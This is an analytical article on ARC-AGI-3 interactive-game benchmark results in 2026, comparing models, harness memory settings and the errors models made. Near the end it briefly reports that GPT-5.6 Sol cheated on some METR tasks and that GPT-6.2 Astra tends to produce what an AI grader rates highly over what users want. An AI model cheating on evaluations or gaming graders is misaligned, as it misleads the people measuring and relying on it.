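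GPT-5.5's habit of reconsidering what kind of game it was playing fits this explanation best. In ar25 it named the mirror effect and then went on to Tetris, Frogger and Pong. A model that loses its reasoning after each move would do something like this, because it would see the board and its list of moves but have no record that it had ruled out Tetris ten moves earlier. Breakout would come back in ls20 for the same reason. The lost reasoning could explain why a model returns to a comparison it had dropped, but not why it made the comparison in the first place.

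The fit is weaker than it first appears, because ARC Prize observed this behaviour in analysis mode. In that mode GPT-5.5 could probably read its earlier ideas on later turns, but it still did not settle on one.

Limited memory explains Opus 4.7's fixed theories less well. In ka59, Opus decided within the first 37 actions that a click teleports a character, while most or all of the level was still in view. It kept that belief in the second level even as click after click failed to fill a target. Those failures were recent enough for Opus to see, and a better memory would only have given it more of the same evidence.

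Truncation could still have made such a theory harder to correct, though it cannot explain how Opus arrived at it. Opus repeated its conclusions in its notes, so they stayed in its context, but the frames they were based on dropped out after about 40 turns. After that, Opus could no longer check its note that a click teleports a character against the clicks that had suggested it.

The timing in the other runs is mixed evidence that forgetting caused Opus's errors. In cd82, Opus had seen what both important keys do by step 6, so for dozens of turns it had everything it needed to look for the connection, which makes forgetting a poor explanation. In cn04, Opus discovered the right way to place a shape 37 steps before its false idea about the top row, so the discovery may just have been dropping out of view. In ar25, Opus found the movable axis at step 227 and later drifted to rules that did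 not exist. Truncation could explain the drift if it came more than about 40 turns after the discovery, but the foundation does not say when it happened.

Forgetting may matter most for the failure to learn from a win. The foundation recommends explicitly checking why a level was won, which requires a record of the level. If Opus needed 136 actions for the first level of ar25, about two-thirds of those actions were already out of view when it won, and the rest disappeared over the next 40 or so turns. Unless Opus had written down what it did and why, it could not have carried out the check later.

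Still, poor memory cannot explain all of the May results. Lencevicius also examined the published runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash on all 25 public games. In the standard harness, the model completed 39 of the 47 first and second levels it reached, compared with 47 of 50 in the Provider Adapter harness. From the fourth level on, it completed 15 of 26 in the standard harness and 63 of 75 in the Provider Adapter harness. Lencevicius warns that these rates mostly reflect where each run stopped, but they show that a capable model could win most early levels with the standard harness's limited memory. In the examples the foundation describes, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed on the first and second levels.

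Other models' scores in the standard harness support the same conclusion. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists 0.80% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 81.17% for a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.2, so the harness did not force every model to fail. It is more likely that the May models were too weak to succeed without support that the harness did not provide, while some later models could manage without it.

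### The case for a plain setup

The foundation wanted its official scores to measure the model rather than the skill of whoever wrote the software around it. It gave every model the same instructions and no added tools, so differences in scores should reflect differences between models. The foundation compares this setup to a person walking into a testing centre without preparation.

Custom software can defeat that purpose entirely. To show this, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves. A harness can also help in subtler ways, for example by supplying strategies that work only in this kind of game.

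The foundation's main experimental evidence is an early trial in which it hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. Duke University's harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87 but left it at 0.0% on bp35. The foundation concluded that engineered harnesses do well on games their designers know, but that this success does not carry over to unfamiliar games.

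The example does not support that conclusion very well. Neither game was among the three the researchers had built the harness for, although The Decoder calls the first known and the second unfamiliar. According to the foundation, the harness worked extremely well on one new game and not at all on another. That is a good reason to distrust a score from a handful of games. It also shows that Opus 4.6 could play tr87 far better than its official result suggested.

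Using the same harness for every model does not make their scores fully comparable if the harness keeps only what each model writes down, because some models then have more memory of their play than others. Opus 4.7 received its own reasoning back, while GPT-5.5 received little more than a list of its moves. GPT-5.5 still scored higher, at 0.43% to Opus 4.7's 0.18%, which suggests that notes alone were not enough to raise the score of a model of that generation much above zero.

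Comparing the models with people raises a similar problem. ARC Prize points out that the human testers had no scratch pad, and the plain setup matches theirs in that way. But people don't lose every thought after pressing a key, and they may remember an important event from 100 moves ago. A harness that retains a model's reasoning is closer to how people play in this respect, even if it is less uniform across companies.

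### Chollet's reply and the second harness

After OpenAI published its results, Chollet ruled out harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, The Decoder reports. He accepted general settings that a company did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that every user of its interface can turn on. Retained reasoning and compaction count as general settings, since they carry no information about the games.

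Chollet acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons unequal, but considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. He also mentioned long discussions with OpenAI about how to test its models, particularly with compaction. The Decoder interprets his reply as a concession that the foundation's test had disadvantaged GPT-5.6 Sol. His reply is also consistent with the foundation's prediction in its April paper that the most general ideas from harness research would become part of the companies' own services.

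In September, ARC Prize announced that it would report results from two harnesses. It kept the standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and it believes a future general AI should be able to solve the games through that interface. It added the Provider Adapter harness to find out how well a model performs with the memory features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize's testing policy now requires it to report the two results separately and label each with the harness used.

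GPT-6 Astra shows how much the choice can matter. Its best scores on the semi-private games were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. These come from different reasoning settings, so the full results give a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
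| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The amount of reasoning affected the score a great deal with the standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter harness, perhaps because a model that has to work out the game again on every turn needs more reasoning each time.

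Oddly, Astra scored twice as high on the standard harness with no private reasoning as it did at the low setting. This may be because the harness kept the model's visible replies but discarded its private reasoning. With private reasoning switched off, the model may have done all its thinking in the visible reply, while at the low setting it may have lost some of that thinking by doing it privately.

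Better memory also lowered the cost of the run at the maximum setting, from $26,098 with the standard harness to $17,332 with the Provider Adapter. Across the cases solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. But her headline overstates the harness's contribution. With the standard harness, Astra's official score was 62.7%, about 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The change of harness added at most about 37 points more.

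## Whether later models still make these errors

By late 2026, the three errors no longer kept the best models from completing ARC-AGI-3 games. Models improved first at turning observations into rules, but they continued to have trouble after an early win for longer. It is less clear whether they stopped mistaking unfamiliar games for familiar ones, because the ARC Prize Foundation wrote little about this in its notes on later models.

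### Scores and setups

The foundation published its newest results on 4 December 2026. The table combines them, as Faisal reports them, with earlier official scores.

| Model | Month (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
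| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The first three models came out before the foundation introduced its second harness. The foundation had little time to test Opus 5 and used only one reasoning setting, High, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Fable 5.2's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without naming the harness. That score was presumably obtained with the Provider Adapter, since Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the standard harness.

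All seven models played under the instructions the foundation revised in June, and the standard harness apparently kept its tight memory limits throughout. The rise from 1.5% to 81.2% in that column therefore mostly reflects changes in the models.

### Opus 4.8: better rules, same trouble after a win

In June, ARC Prize wrote that Opus 4.8 read the games as objects and systems, while Opus 4.7 had read them as pictures. The clearest example is ar25, the mirror game. By frame 5, Opus 4.8 had noted that the orange piece moved three cells right when the blue one moved three cells left, and placed the mirror's axis at column 31. It won the first level in 24 actions, while Opus 4.7 took 136.

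Opus 4.7 may also have noticed the mirrored movement early on, but a player can use a rule that includes the axis to predict where each piece will land and plan moves. The models that made the first error could not plan this way.

In dc22, Opus 4.8 discovered at frame 30 that toggles connect the parts of a maze, and it won three levels. It then took about 490 actions on the fourth, going through five conflicting theories and repeating identical clicks. This closely resembles the third error, but it happened a few levels later. Opus 4.8 also showed both of the habits that the foundation had attributed separately to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in May, since it kept switching theories and kept repeating a move that did not work.

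Opus 4.8 may have wavered partly because it could no longer see most of its earlier attempts at the level. Lost memory doesn't explain why it repeated identical clicks, because those failures were recent enough for it to see.

The improvement was also uneven. Opus 4.8 made no progress in tr87, although most models make some there.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: right rules, failed plans

Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* quotes at length from the foundation's notes on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the notes, the model almost always worked out a game's core mechanics, and when it lost, it failed later, in planning or execution. It was the first leading model that the foundation verified as completing a whole game.

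The notes include an example from lp85, in which the player moves tiles along connected tracks. GPT-5.6 Sol worked out that moving one tile a step to the right would let a vertical loop move another tile without disturbing the first. It had identified the purpose of the move as well as its effect. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had worked out how to turn the container but not why it should.

The foundation attributed the remaining failures to limited reasoning, saying that the model could not combine what it had learned when a plan needed a longer chain of inference. But the foundation used the standard harness, and OpenAI later found that the model played much better when it could remember more. Weak planning and forgotten plans look much the same in a replay, so forgetting probably caused some of these failures.

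Before OpenAI published its experiment, Alberto argued that execution at this level depends mostly on memory and planning, and that better supporting software could raise the score to 50%. The score reached 38.3% on the public games with OpenAI's two settings.

### Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra: rules as notation

Opus 5 came out two weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol and scored nearly four times as high. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it completed five public games that no model had finished before, four of them at or above human level. It was the first model the foundation's researchers had seen translate the games into algebra and write its own equations for reflections.

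A simple equation shows why this helps. If a mirror's axis is at column *a*, a piece at column *x* has its image at column 2*a* − *x*. With the axis at column 31, a piece at column 28 has its image at column 34. If the player moves the axis, only the value of *a* changes. The second level of ar25, where Opus 4.7 got stuck, introduces an axis that the player can move.

GPT-6 Astra developed a shorthand for each game. In s5i5, ARC Prize found a plan to extend one coloured mechanism to length 3, retract another to length 2 and then shorten the first to length 1. A note from wa30 recorded the turn, the player's position, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. The model can carry notes this short from one level to the next without filling its limited context, and it can check them against the next frame.

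Notes can be precise and still be false, as when Opus 4.7 formed a definite theory in cn04 about a progress bar that did not exist. Astra's action counts are better evidence than the precision of its notes that its rules were mostly right. With the Provider Adapter harness at the maximum reasoning setting, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. It could not have done that if it had often spent dozens of moves testing false theories, such as that a block breaks like a Breakout brick.

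ARC Prize also watched Astra play in PRO-LONG, a research harness in which the model can run its own code. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It then wrote programs for combat and the patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what happened.

ARC Prize's account focuses on what Astra did well. With the standard harness, Astra missed more than a third of the available score, and replays of those runs would be the best place to look for any remaining instances of the three errors.

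### Which error went first

Of the five games the foundation described in May, ar25 offers the most direct comparison between models in the same harness. For the other four, the most detailed evidence comes from the completed runs that Lehmann and colleagues and Rodionov recorded with their own software. These runs show that, with enough support, a model could avoid the errors or complete a game despite them, but they don't show when any of the errors stopped occurring in the standard harness.

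The failure to turn observations into rules seems to have declined first. Opus 4.8 had partly overcome it in June, and by July GPT-5.6 Sol usually worked out the games' mechanics. Failures after a win were still prominent in the June notes on Opus 4.8, but this does not mean that they had become more likely after each win, because models were winning more of the opening levels and so had more chances to fail afterward.

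It is harder to tell whether later models still confuse ARC-AGI-3 games with familiar ones, because the published notes on these models focus on mechanics and plans and contain little about comparisons with Tetris or Breakout. Later models may still make such comparisons but be harmed less by them, since the successful runs in which Liu and colleagues found outside analogies came mostly from newer models.

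### Better reasoning or practice on similar games?

The foundation credits Opus 5's gains to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder raises the possibility that Anthropic trained the model on similar puzzles, since it developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 and its format became public. Annotators could have labelled useful actions, failed attempts and recoveries, and reinforcement learning could then have rewarded exploring and correcting mistakes. Anthropic has not explained the gains.

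After OpenAI's o3-preview scored over 75% on the earlier ARC-AGI-1 test in December 2024, The Decoder wrote that labs were tuning their systems to ARC's particular logic.

Guanghan Ning's Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, provides some outside evidence. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, statistically tied with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5. But on ARC-AGI-3, Opus 5 had scored 30.2%, while Anthropic's "Fable-class" models had scored around 20%. Opus 5 also improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

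In one of Ning's games, a puzzle built from common mechanics, Opus 5 correctly stated the hidden rules before its first move. It had not yet seen any action take effect, so it must have inferred them from the opening position and its knowledge of such puzzles. GPT-5.5 made a similar guess when it compared ls20 to Breakout, but its guess was wrong. In another of Ning's games, which combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thought these results were consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on data from the same genre, though results on Witness cannot show what data Anthropic used.

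If Ning is right, Opus 5 may still rely on familiar games but have learned more of them, including some that better fit ARC-AGI-3. The second error would then become rarer on ARC-AGI-3 but return on games different enough from those the model had learned.

However, two games are weak evidence for that. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize objected that a puzzle with conventional mechanics may not test novelty, and that a poor result on one unusual game could be an isolated regression. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite a far lower total score. Since Opus 5 did improve on Witness overall, Kamradt wanted detailed results from more unfamiliar tasks before judging how broad the gain was. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness, though they were far smaller than its gains on ARC-AGI-3.

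Even that difference in size is hard to interpret. ARC-AGI-3 weights late levels so heavily that a model can gain many points from a moderate improvement in ability once it starts getting past the early ones. The same improvement would raise its score less on a benchmark that gave late levels less weight.

Testing on hidden games doesn't settle the matter either, because a developer can specialise in the format without seeing them. The new mechanics in the semi-private games only make memorised solutions an unlikely explanation for the high scores. The foundation reserves its fully private games for its ARC-AGI-3 competition, which Faisal reports Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. A system prepared for this one competition could evidently do well on games its developers had never seen.

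The spread of scores suggests that publicity alone was not enough for a model to score well. In October, nearly seven months after the test came out, ARC Prize recorded 0.42% for Meta's Muse Spark Open and 0.17% for Inception's Mercury 3 Preview. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash reached 78.1% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, a gap much like that of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in spring. Some of these low-scoring models may well make the same errors as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

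Differences between models from the same company are more informative, since those models may share some training methods. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82%, Sonnet 5.5 72.44% and Fable 5.2 97.72%. If practice on similar games were the main cause and all three had received it, Haiku would probably have scored higher. But Haiku may have had less of this practice or learned less from it, and the foundation may not have used the same harness for all three.

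Both causes most likely contributed. Practice on interactive puzzles can teach a model the general skill of testing its guesses, and stronger models probably get more out of such practice. The Witness results make it plausible that some of Opus 5's gain was specific to this kind of game, but they don't show how much. They also provide no evidence about GPT-6 Astra, which did far better.

### Can language models build causal world models?

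Some commentators saw the low scores as a sign of a deeper limitation. Alberto suggested that people handle new problems better because their mental model of the world is more detailed than that of an AI trained on language alone. A stronger version of this claim is that language models cannot build causal world models, which predict the effects even of actions nobody has tried.

The stronger claim does not hold for these games. ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to test whether AI could build causal world models efficiently, and it concluded in September that Astra can. Even GPT-5.5, whose errors helped prompt such doubts, completed most of the public games in Rodionov's first study by writing programs that predicted them.

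Rodionov's software helped by saving the model's ideas and stopping plans that failed, but it didn't contain the rules of the games, so GPT-5.5 had to find them itself. Strands Agents offers similar evidence from Opus 5, which completed every level and scored 99.95% with the company's general-purpose agent software, presumably on the public games. Strands Agents was promoting its own product, and its test conditions differed from those behind the official 30.2% score, but the result suggests that Opus 5 could learn the games' rules with suitable support.

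Alberto's weaker claim is harder to test. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately and to call tools, so their success does not show that learning from text alone would have been enough.

The games also make it easier to build a causal model because their mechanics are deterministic. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so one failed prediction is enough to refute a rule. Where results vary by chance, a player needs many trials to tell a wrong rule from bad luck. ARC Prize stresses that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

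### Unfamiliar websites and tools

In May, the ARC Prize Foundation predicted that AI agents would often fail in exactly the same ways on unfamiliar websites, internal tools and dashboards. It offered no examples from real work, but reasoned that such work, like the games, requires an agent to explore an interface, form a theory and revise it when evidence contradicts it.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 but appears able to complete long software projects, which suggests that the same failures are not equally common in all long tasks. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, estimated that the model had a time horizon of 71 hours, meaning that it completes tasks that take skilled humans that long about half the time. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR does not consider it robust. The 95% confidence interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, because METR threw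 out attempts in which the model had cheated and was left without data for several long tasks. But even 13 hours is far longer than the eight minutes or so that people typically needed to solve an ARC-AGI-3 game.

This is evidence against a simple link between the games and real work, but it doesn't settle the foundation's narrower prediction. That prediction was about tools that nobody had described to the agent in advance, whereas software tasks come with a stated goal and familiar programming languages.

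A closer case is Slay the Spire 2, a card game that came out after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ended. OpenAI reports that the model beat one of the game's randomised daily challenges while working in Codex, the company's coding agent. However, the game is the sequel to a well-known one and explains its cards in words. Most office software also provides familiar cues, such as a button labelled "Save", so knowledge of similar programs will help an agent more often than it misleads one. ARC-AGI-3's designers deliberately removed such cues.

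Studies of agents at work have found failures that look related. The 14 failure types that Cemri and colleagues identified in teams of AI agents include repeated steps, lost conversation history and incomplete checking of results. The repeated steps resemble Opus 4.8's identical clicks in dc22, and the incomplete checking resembles the unexamined win in ka59. But the resemblance is in behaviour, and an agent can repeat a step for many reasons besides a false theory of how its tools work. The agents in that study also ran on much older models.

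Researchers could test directly whether a model's errors in ARC-AGI-3 predict its errors in office work by giving it invented office software with a stated task and a few controls that work in unusual ways. They could count how often the model sees an effect without understanding its purpose, assumes the program works like one it knows, or applies a wrong lesson from an earlier success, and then compare those counts with the same model's ARC-AGI-3 replays.

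Experience with the newest models suggests that their main weakness in everyday use may be a different one. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants. He says it is good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not match the user's intent. This somewhat resembles Opus 4.7 chasing a progress bar in cn04, since both models pursued a sign of success instead of the goal, although Astra's users had told it what they wanted and Opus had no instructions. Zvi's judgement rests on impressions and user reports, but the same model scored 100% on games in which the player has to work out the goal alone.
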